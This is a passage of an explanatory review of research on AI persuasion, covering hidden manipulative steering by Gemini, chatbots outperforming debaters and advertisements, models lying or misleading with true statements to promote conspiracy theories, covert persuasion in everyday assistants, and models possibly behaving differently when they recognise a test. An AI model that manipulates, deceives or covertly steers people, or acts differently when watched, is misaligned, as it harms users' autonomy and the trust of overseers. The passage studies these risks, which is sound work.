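Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting British police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

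The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. In the explicit steering condition, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for facial recognition, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the non-explicit steering condition, it had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Participants in both conditions exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini. The control group instead read information cards. The cards were also one-sided, which makes the comparison a harder test for the chatbot than one with a group given no information.

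Afterwards, participants gave their view again and made two decisions that seemed to have consequences. One involved no money, such as whether to sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. The other involved a bonus payment of a few pounds or dollars at most. Participants could give part of it to a campaign group, invest it in the strategy they had just chosen, or swap it for a trial supply of the supplement. They believed the money was real, but the researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told them so at the end.

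Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards Gemini's side, or the cards' side in the control group. They counted it as strengthened if a participant who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. These rules are fairly crude, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

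They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the policy studies, 174 people in the control group flipped and 379 didn't, so the odds were 0.46. With non-explicit steering, 232 flipped and 276 didn't, so the odds were 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of about 1.83. The share who flipped was 31% in the control group and 46% with steering. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards.

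The table gives the odds ratio for explicit steering first and for non-explicit steering second.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition or adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

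The effects on belief were largest in finance, where 65% of people flipped after explicit steering, compared with 35% after reading the cards. The effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, 62% of people invested some of their bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% of the control group. Since they could invest in whatever strategy they had chosen, this may reflect confidence in their plan more than obedience to Gemini. In policy, about 15% gave money after talking to Gemini and 12% after reading the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

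On health topics, Gemini was sometimes less persuasive than the cards. With non-explicit steering, 50% of people became more convinced of the view they started with, compared with 58% in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on medical topics made the model stiff and repetitive, and participants rated it as less knowledgeable and less helpful than in the other domains. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users. The differences between domains are therefore partly due to differences in the cards.

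Results also differed by country, but the evidence doesn't give a separate effect size for each one. Akbulut and colleagues pooled the conditions and compared how often each outcome occurred in each country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only five. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them became more convinced. Because the conditions were pooled, these comparisons show that people in different countries responded differently to the studies as a whole, not that Gemini had more influence in one country than in another.

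### Did more manipulation mean more influence?

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having another language model search Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative techniques, including false urgency, false promises, and appeals to guilt and fear. It detected at least one technique in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% with non-explicit steering, when Gemini had no instructions to use them.

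Yet none of the four policy measures differed significantly between the two steering conditions, even though Gemini manipulated more than three times as often in one as in the other. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No technique was significantly associated with behaviour. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

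Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy and that evaluators should measure both. That seems right, but their results don't show that manipulation is ineffective. They compared explicit and non-explicit steering twelve times across the three domains. Explicit steering had a significantly larger effect in three comparisons, all concerning beliefs, and non-explicit steering never did. The odds ratio was at least slightly higher with explicit steering in eleven comparisons and equal in the other. Manipulation may well have a modest advantage that the individual comparisons were too small to detect.

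Kowal and colleagues made a similar objection to an earlier safety report, in which Google found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but found no evidence that it did so more effectively. They pointed out that the average odds of flipping someone's belief had more than doubled between the two models, and that the margins of error were too wide to rule out a real increase. The later paper covers only Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't settle whether that model manipulates more effectively than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

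### How far to trust the tests

Simulated users don't behave much like people, though they are convenient. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% with non-explicit steering. The researchers attribute these increases to differences in how real and simulated participants converse.

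Other studies have also found differences between simulated and real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares AI agents' success at tasks with simulated users and with real Americans. Agents succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks where they never succeeded with simulated users, but only 39% of the time on tasks where they succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time. Those tasks did not involve manipulation. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) is more relevant because it examines changes in belief. The researchers gave language models a tailored description of each participant and exactly the information that the participant had seen, and the models still struggled to reproduce how people's beliefs changed.

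Kowal and colleagues accept that simulated users are unrealistic, but reply that APE scores what the persuader writes, regardless of its effect on the simulated user. This is a good defence of the first-message results, but a weaker one for longer conversations, because the persuader's later messages respond to what the simulated user has said. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a different model as the listener and got similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. This shows that the rankings don't depend much on which model is the listener, but the order could still be different with human listeners.

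The automated graders are another weak point. Inspect Evals uses a yes-or-no grade for APE because a grader using a 100-point scale had been little better than random. Kran and colleagues found that Gemini, when used as a grader, graded its own family of models more leniently for brand bias than the other graders did, which is one reason to use three graders from different companies.

Akbulut and colleagues' grader was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline cases. They reply that experts agreed with the grader more than with lay people, but agreement between the experts and the grader scored only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in behaviour, but neither figure is likely to be exact.

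Human trials use real people instead of simulated ones, but the situations are still artificial. The participants were paid to spend a short time on a choice they hadn't asked to make, and in the policy studies they couldn't leave the browser window to look anything up. In everyday life, the effect might have been weaker because they could have checked a claim or asked a friend, or stronger if they were using an assistant they had trusted for years. Akbulut and colleagues concede that an online study is necessarily removed from real life, but argue that realistic topics and money at stake bring it somewhat closer.

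Ethics puts a firmer limit on what trials can show, since researchers can't talk people into ruinous investments to see whether it works. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small effects are still informative, because a harm that is minor for each person may be serious across a society. For the worst topics, such as recruiting terrorists, even a small trial would be unethical, so Kowal and colleagues measure a model's attempts to persuade rather than its success. They argue that even a very low success rate would be dangerous.

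Finally, a model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. APE's standard prompt announces a research study and tells the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. When Kowal and colleagues removed both sentences, Gemini 3 Pro's attempts on the obviously harmful topics fell to 75%. This shows that wording matters, but it doesn't establish whether the model had recognised a test, because removing the demand for effort could have had the same effect. Randomised trials don't remove the problem, because the model still receives an experimenter's instructions even when it is talking to a real person. Monitoring real usage is much less vulnerable, because the conversations would have taken place anyway.

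## How persuasive AI systems are in experiments, and why

AI systems can now change people's minds in typed conversation more effectively than champion debaters and professional fundraisers can. This is strong evidence for premise 1, that AI systems can change what people believe and do, although the effect of a single conversation mostly fades within months. The experiments in this section test overt persuasion, in which a model openly argues for one side, rather than hidden steering by a trusted adviser.

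### The mixed early record

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the results of experiments that compared persuasion by language models with persuasion by people. They screened 112 papers and found only seven suitable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. On average, the persuasiveness of models and people differed by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

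But the individual results varied widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation came from real differences between the experiments and the rest from chance. This isn't surprising, because the experiments had little in common. Some tested short vaccination messages written by GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, while others tested whole conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One measured whether people took a persuader's advice in a quiz, and others measured support for a policy. In Hölbling and colleagues' analysis, the model, topic and format together seemed to explain most of the variation, but none had a significant effect by itself. With only 12 results, analysing several factors at once can easily produce patterns that are due to chance.

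The search ended in May 2025, so the average describes models that are now well out of date. The human persuaders were often weak too. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) note that in earlier political studies the human messages came from non-experts on crowdsourcing websites and could be of poor quality. A tie with these writers is weak evidence of how a model would do against a professional persuader.

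### Models against debaters and fundraisers

The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Besides ordinary people, the researchers recruited the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from the world championships, and professional canvassers. The AI systems were leading models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In all, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

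In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on one of ten British policy questions. They then discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

The experts researched their issues in advance, practised for hours and competed for bonuses of £1,000, but the AI models were still more persuasive. In the first two experiments, talking to an AI moved people's opinions 13.9 points further along a 100-point scale than the control conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job, moved opinions by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 less than the AI did in the same experiment. The researchers found no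 individual human who did better than the AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more. Claude got somewhat more people to donate, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

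So the models' advantage extends beyond survey answers to donations. But giving away part of a £1 windfall is easy to agree to, and the advantage might not hold for large or regular donations.

The rules also put the humans at some disadvantage. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. In ordinary life, a campaigner can paste in a prepared answer. The experiments paired strangers, so they don't show whether an AI would out-persuade a friend or a family doctor. They didn't test speech either, and some of the canvassers' skill may depend on being heard and seen.

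### Elections and campaign advertisements

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots around three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. They knew the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Afterwards, the two groups' average preferences differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for their initial preferences. The difference was 10.0 points among 1,530 people in Canada and 9.9 points among 2,118 in Poland.

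Each of these figures combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. If both Canadian chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved its participants by about five points. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with the 13.9 points in the experiments with debaters, where the control group heard no political argument.

The American effect was probably small because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. Chatbots shifted opinion much more on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among voters without an extreme view, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Even strong opponents ended up about 15 points more favourable than a control group.

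David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after talking to the pro-Harris model, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after talking to the pro-Trump model.

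In the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one of the journal's referees doubted that a shift of two or three points would mean much in a national campaign full of competing messages. The referee also suspected that people willing to spend several minutes talking politics with a chatbot are unusually open to persuasion. These are fair objections to predictions about elections, but they cast little doubt on the finding that the conversations changed minds.

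*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two experiments. The first compared chatbots directly with a video advertisement, which is more reliable than comparing results from separate studies with different participants and questions. Some people watched a 30- to 60-second advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that a state's residents pay. Others discussed the question with a chatbot, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the advertisement raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

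Chen and colleagues planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Instead, they used a figure from one of their earlier studies, adjusted for differences between the two samples. By that estimate, the advertisement moved 5.9% of people, compared with 13.6% for the chatbots. The chatbots also had more time. They typically wrote about 600 words per conversation, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation persuades more people than an advertisement, but not whether the AI is more persuasive per minute of attention.

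Persuasiveness also varied by model. In the second experiment, which Chen and colleagues ran in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

### Size, training and personal data

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of why some models are more persuasive than others. The researchers had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and varied each model's size, training, instructions and the information it had about the person. Points in the table are on a 100-point scale of opinion.

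| Change | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 points |
| A later version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 points |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, in open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, in companies' own finished models | 0.6 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 points |

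Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain was modest for such an expensive change. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but had different post-training, and the gap in persuasiveness between them was more than twice the gain from ten times the computing power. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed, and it may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. In one method, they trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the second model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This made a small version of Llama, Meta's freely available model, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate successful conversations had no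 significant effect.

The result for Llama matters for safety because people can run a small open model on their own computers, where any safeguards that OpenAI or Anthropic puts on its products don't apply. A campaign could use a persuasive model without needing access to one of the best models.

Personal information added little to persuasion, although people have worried a lot about political messages tailored to each voter. The levers study was big enough to detect a small benefit, but personalization never added more than one point with any method. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion.

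In these experiments, the models could personalise their arguments using only a few facts about each person, such as age, party and ideology, along with the person's opinion on the issue and their reasons for it. None of the experiments tested an assistant that had helped someone with their work and their marriage for three years, which would have far more information about them.

Argyle and colleagues also found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The levers study, which had many more participants, did find an advantage for conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more.

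Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal data would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed.

### Why the number of claims matters

The levers study compared eight sets of instructions. One was simply "Be as persuasive as you can". The others suggested particular strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. Concentrating on facts worked best. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences.

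Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions, and 75% among the companies' own finished models.

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, an AI has an advantage because it can produce text almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this idea with a version of the AI set to write messages about as long as the debaters' and to wait about as long before sending them. In the same experiment, the researchers tried to improve the debaters with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments.

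| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

When a frontier model was restricted to roughly 55 words a message, it was about as persuasive as coached champion debaters. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Coaching could help the debaters choose better arguments, but it lengthened their messages by only five words, and they still couldn't write 294 words in a second as the unrestricted AI could.

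This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the AI's output themselves. But it isn't conclusive, because they changed the length and speed of replies together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply probably also makes a conversation duller. Participants enjoyed talking to the restricted AI less, by 6.4 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further, by about 11.8 points each, as one would expect if the loss of information mattered most.

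The human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts.

It is still unclear why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. The researchers say they can't distinguish these explanations with their data. This matters because the first two look like rational persuasion, while the third is closer to manipulation and resembles the earlier example of a tenant who receives sixty findings about rent control in two minutes.

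Chen and colleagues' results don't fully fit this account. Their study used the same fact-based instructions as the levers study and found no overall benefit. The instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. When another model rated the conversations for ten strategies, heavy use of sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. Urging the person to do something, such as sign a petition, had the strongest association with persuasion, while an argumentative manner was associated with less. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may suggest a petition mainly to people who already seem convinced.

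Lin and colleagues told their models to avoid facts and evidence. This reduced the gap between the two groups from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that forbidding facts may make a model worse in other ways too. That could explain some of the drop, but not why a fluent, polite chatbot lost most of its influence in both countries.

Based on these experiments, the best available explanation for why AI beats people in typed debate is that it gives more information. The experiments don't show that telling a model to use more facts will always help. Newer models may already use plenty of facts when asked to persuade, and if so, further instructions could just make them sound like a report.

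### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web access check 466,769 claims from the levers study, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

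The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of supplying many facts, since a model asked for twenty-five facts about a local planning dispute may run out of accurate ones.

People are poor at noticing inaccurate claims, which makes it risky to rely on them to filter out errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive.

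Errors can also favour one side. Vargiu and Nai point out that in every country where Lin and colleagues ran experiments, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to be truthful. A campaign could therefore mislead voters without intending to.

### Whether truth has an advantage

People might still be harder to persuade of falsehoods than of truths, because there is usually better evidence for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

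The table gives the average change in belief. Except where noted, the models had permission to lie.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

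Truth had no consistent advantage when the models could lie. GPT-4o was about equally good at spreading and correcting false beliefs, and its ordinary safeguards made hardly any difference. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, but barely affected its ability to debunk them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. This explains only part of the drop, because the model was also clearly less persuasive when it did promote the theory.

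It still had some effect, and very few of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues think it was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A model can do this by emphasising suspicious details and leaving out the context that explains them. A fact-checker who examines one sentence at a time will find nothing wrong. The earlier example of eight true findings against rent control works the same way.

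GPT-5.2 was supposed to promote the theories in half of its conversations, but unlike the other models, it argued against them in most of these, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer can evidently build a capable model that won't readily promote such theories, but in early 2026 several leading developers hadn't done so.

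Two other results suggest an advantage for truth. First, very large changes of mind were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when GPT-4o argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Second, debunking had a larger effect on what people said they would post publicly. In the last experiment, participants wrote a practice social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who said they would publish a post supporting their theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a model promoted the theory, that share never rose by more than 9 points, even though people's private beliefs changed just as much. The experiment measured stated intentions because having people actually spread the theories would have been unethical.

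Corrections worked well too. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot then rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about aircraft trails ended at 10%. But this correction was close to ideal, because it came immediately, addressed exactly the claims the person had heard, and included an admission of deceit. Someone who talks to a dishonest chatbot at home is unlikely to get a correction like this.

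The participants were also undecided at the start, so the results may not apply to people who firmly reject a conspiracy theory or have believed one for years.

### What weakens persuasion

Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears with time. About a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American experiment remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. In the levers study, between 36% and 42% remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up, five to ten months after people's conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children.

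An effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is small, but it is remarkable that a 15-minute typed conversation with a stranger still had any effect. Whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect is a separate question, and a more important one for assistants that people use every day.

Knowing that the persuader is an AI doesn't seem to make people much harder to persuade. Lin and colleagues' participants knew this and still changed their minds. The debate study also cites evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

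Warning people that an AI is politically hostile to them reduces its persuasiveness more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an issue such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. In the strongest version of the warning, they also read about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. All of this was true, but the researchers chose different facts for Democrats and Republicans. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds over three rounds of messages.

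The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%), and a milder version reduced it by 23%. A general statement that AI systems can be biased, which didn't mention a party, reduced it significantly less. The warnings didn't make people lose interest, and those who saw the strongest one wrote more and argued back more.

Almost three-quarters of the effect remained despite the warning. ChatGPT was defending the view of most economists in this experiment, so the warning helped people keep beliefs that were probably mistaken. A warning about bias makes people resist a chatbot whether or not it is right, and politicians can issue one about any chatbot whose answers they dislike. By contrast, the instruction to be accurate in Costello and colleagues' experiment weakened persuasion toward false beliefs far more than persuasion toward true ones. But only whoever controls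 the model can give that instruction, and a dishonest campaign won't give it.

Costello and colleagues found that political identity made no reliable difference to how much people changed their minds, and that education made only a small one. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, whichever side the model took. Frequent AI users changed their minds less, perhaps because they had learned to be wary of it, or because early adopters were harder to persuade to begin with.

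## Whether persuasion works in everyday use

Unlike ordinary users, the people who argued with chatbots in those experiments had agreed to discuss a political question. When Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, tested persuasion in everyday use, most of the effect disappeared. So for political opinions, premise 2 (that AI systems can change minds outside experiments) is much less well supported than premise 1.

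### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In the preregistered study *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot that argued against each user's original view of a particular economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally, without revealing that it had been instructed to do so. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

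Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The smaller figure is hard to tell apart from zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. Chance would typically produce a difference of around 0.04 standard deviations between groups of that size, before any adjustment for people's initial views. The true effect of the hidden arguments could therefore be zero, or a few times larger than the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

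The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because it came at the end and its effect probably had less time to fade before Kalla measured it. But even if only 40% of that effect remained, roughly the share other experiments have found after a month, it would still be about four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

### Why one conversation did more

Hiding an AI's intent to persuade probably doesn't make it less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories and found that telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to how much they changed their minds. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which studied persuasion on British policy issues, found that disclosing the intent does reduce persuasion. The two results conflict, but neither suggests that hiding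 the intent weakens persuasion, and if the second is right, hiding it should help.

More likely, the hidden persuader had few opportunities to persuade. People open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan the week's meals, and economic policy rarely comes up in those conversations. When it does, the user is usually trying to get something else done, and can change the subject or close the window.

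A chatbot that has to persuade people without their noticing also can't answer a passing remark with three dozen facts, and facts seem to account for most of the persuasive effect. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that supplied relevant facts without being told to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points on average. An AI that had to argue without facts reduced it by only 3.8 points.

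In the levers study, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion on a 100-point scale. At that rate, a chatbot that made three claims about a policy during eight weeks of ordinary help would move its user by about one point, which is the same order of magnitude as Kalla's result. Kalla's users may have heard more or fewer claims, but this rough calculation shows that a weak effect over eight weeks is compatible with a strong effect per argument.

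Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This seems right about unsolicited persuasion, but it applies less well to people who ask a chatbot a political question, since they start the political conversation themselves.

### The arithmetic of reach

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides political persuasion into two steps. A voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only the second step. To estimate the effect on a whole population, one has to multiply the share of people who have the conversation by the average effect on them and by the fraction of that effect that lasts until it matters.

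A judicial election in Wisconsin in April 2026 provides real figures for the first number. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters the group had identified as undecided and offer to answer their questions. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, replied. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions a similar share, with 73 out of 8,000 people willing to talk politics with an AI.

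If we generously assume that every Wisconsin voter who replied had a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, the conversations would have won over 21% of them, or about 2,100 people. That is 0.19% of everyone who received a text. If 40% of the effect lasted until the vote, about 840 people would have gone to the polls with a different opinion, in an election that Taylor won easily.

Companies that sell this kind of texting give somewhat better figures. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, told NPR in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5% to 10% of people reply and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That means between 0.5% and 2% of recipients have anything like a real conversation.

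By contrast, a company whose assistant people already use reaches a great many people but, going by Kalla's experiment, has only a slight effect on each. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The table compares the campaign with a hypothetical case in which all of those adults use assistants with the same hidden instruction. It doesn't account for persuasion fading over time.

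| | Share reached | Average effect on those reached | Shift across the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin texts, if every reply led to a strong conversation | 0.9% | 21 points | 0.19 points |
| Hidden arguments in assistants that half of adults use | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |

The 1-point shift in the second row includes users with whom the topic never came up, because Kalla averaged over everyone in the group. So on these assumptions, the weak hidden persuader shifts a population more than twice as much as the strong open one. But this requires someone to control the assistants that half the country uses, and no campaign does.

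Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter by chatbot cost between $48 and $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by conventional methods. The chatbots in that study were only about as persuasive as advertisements. By 2026, Chen and colleagues had found that newer models outperform advertisements, which would lower the cost of using chatbots further if nothing else had changed. But in 2025 they judged conventional persuasion much easier to expand, because a campaign with more money can always buy more advertising but can't buy more people who want to chat.

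### When one point matters

If 1% of voters in a two-candidate election switched from the leading candidate to the other, the margin would change by two percentage points. In an election with a million voters, that is 10,000 people. The switch would reverse a result of 50.5% to 49.5%, but a candidate leading by 54% to 46% would still win.

A one-point change in opinion about a policy usually matters less than a one-point change in votes, because people choose candidates for many reasons. If support for a tax falls from 62% to 61%, few politicians will notice.

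One percentage point is still a respectable effect by the standards of political campaigning. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that ordinary campaign text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 American midterms. Advertisements, as mentioned earlier, probably move vote choice by less than one point, yet campaigns pay for both.

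### The sceptics' case

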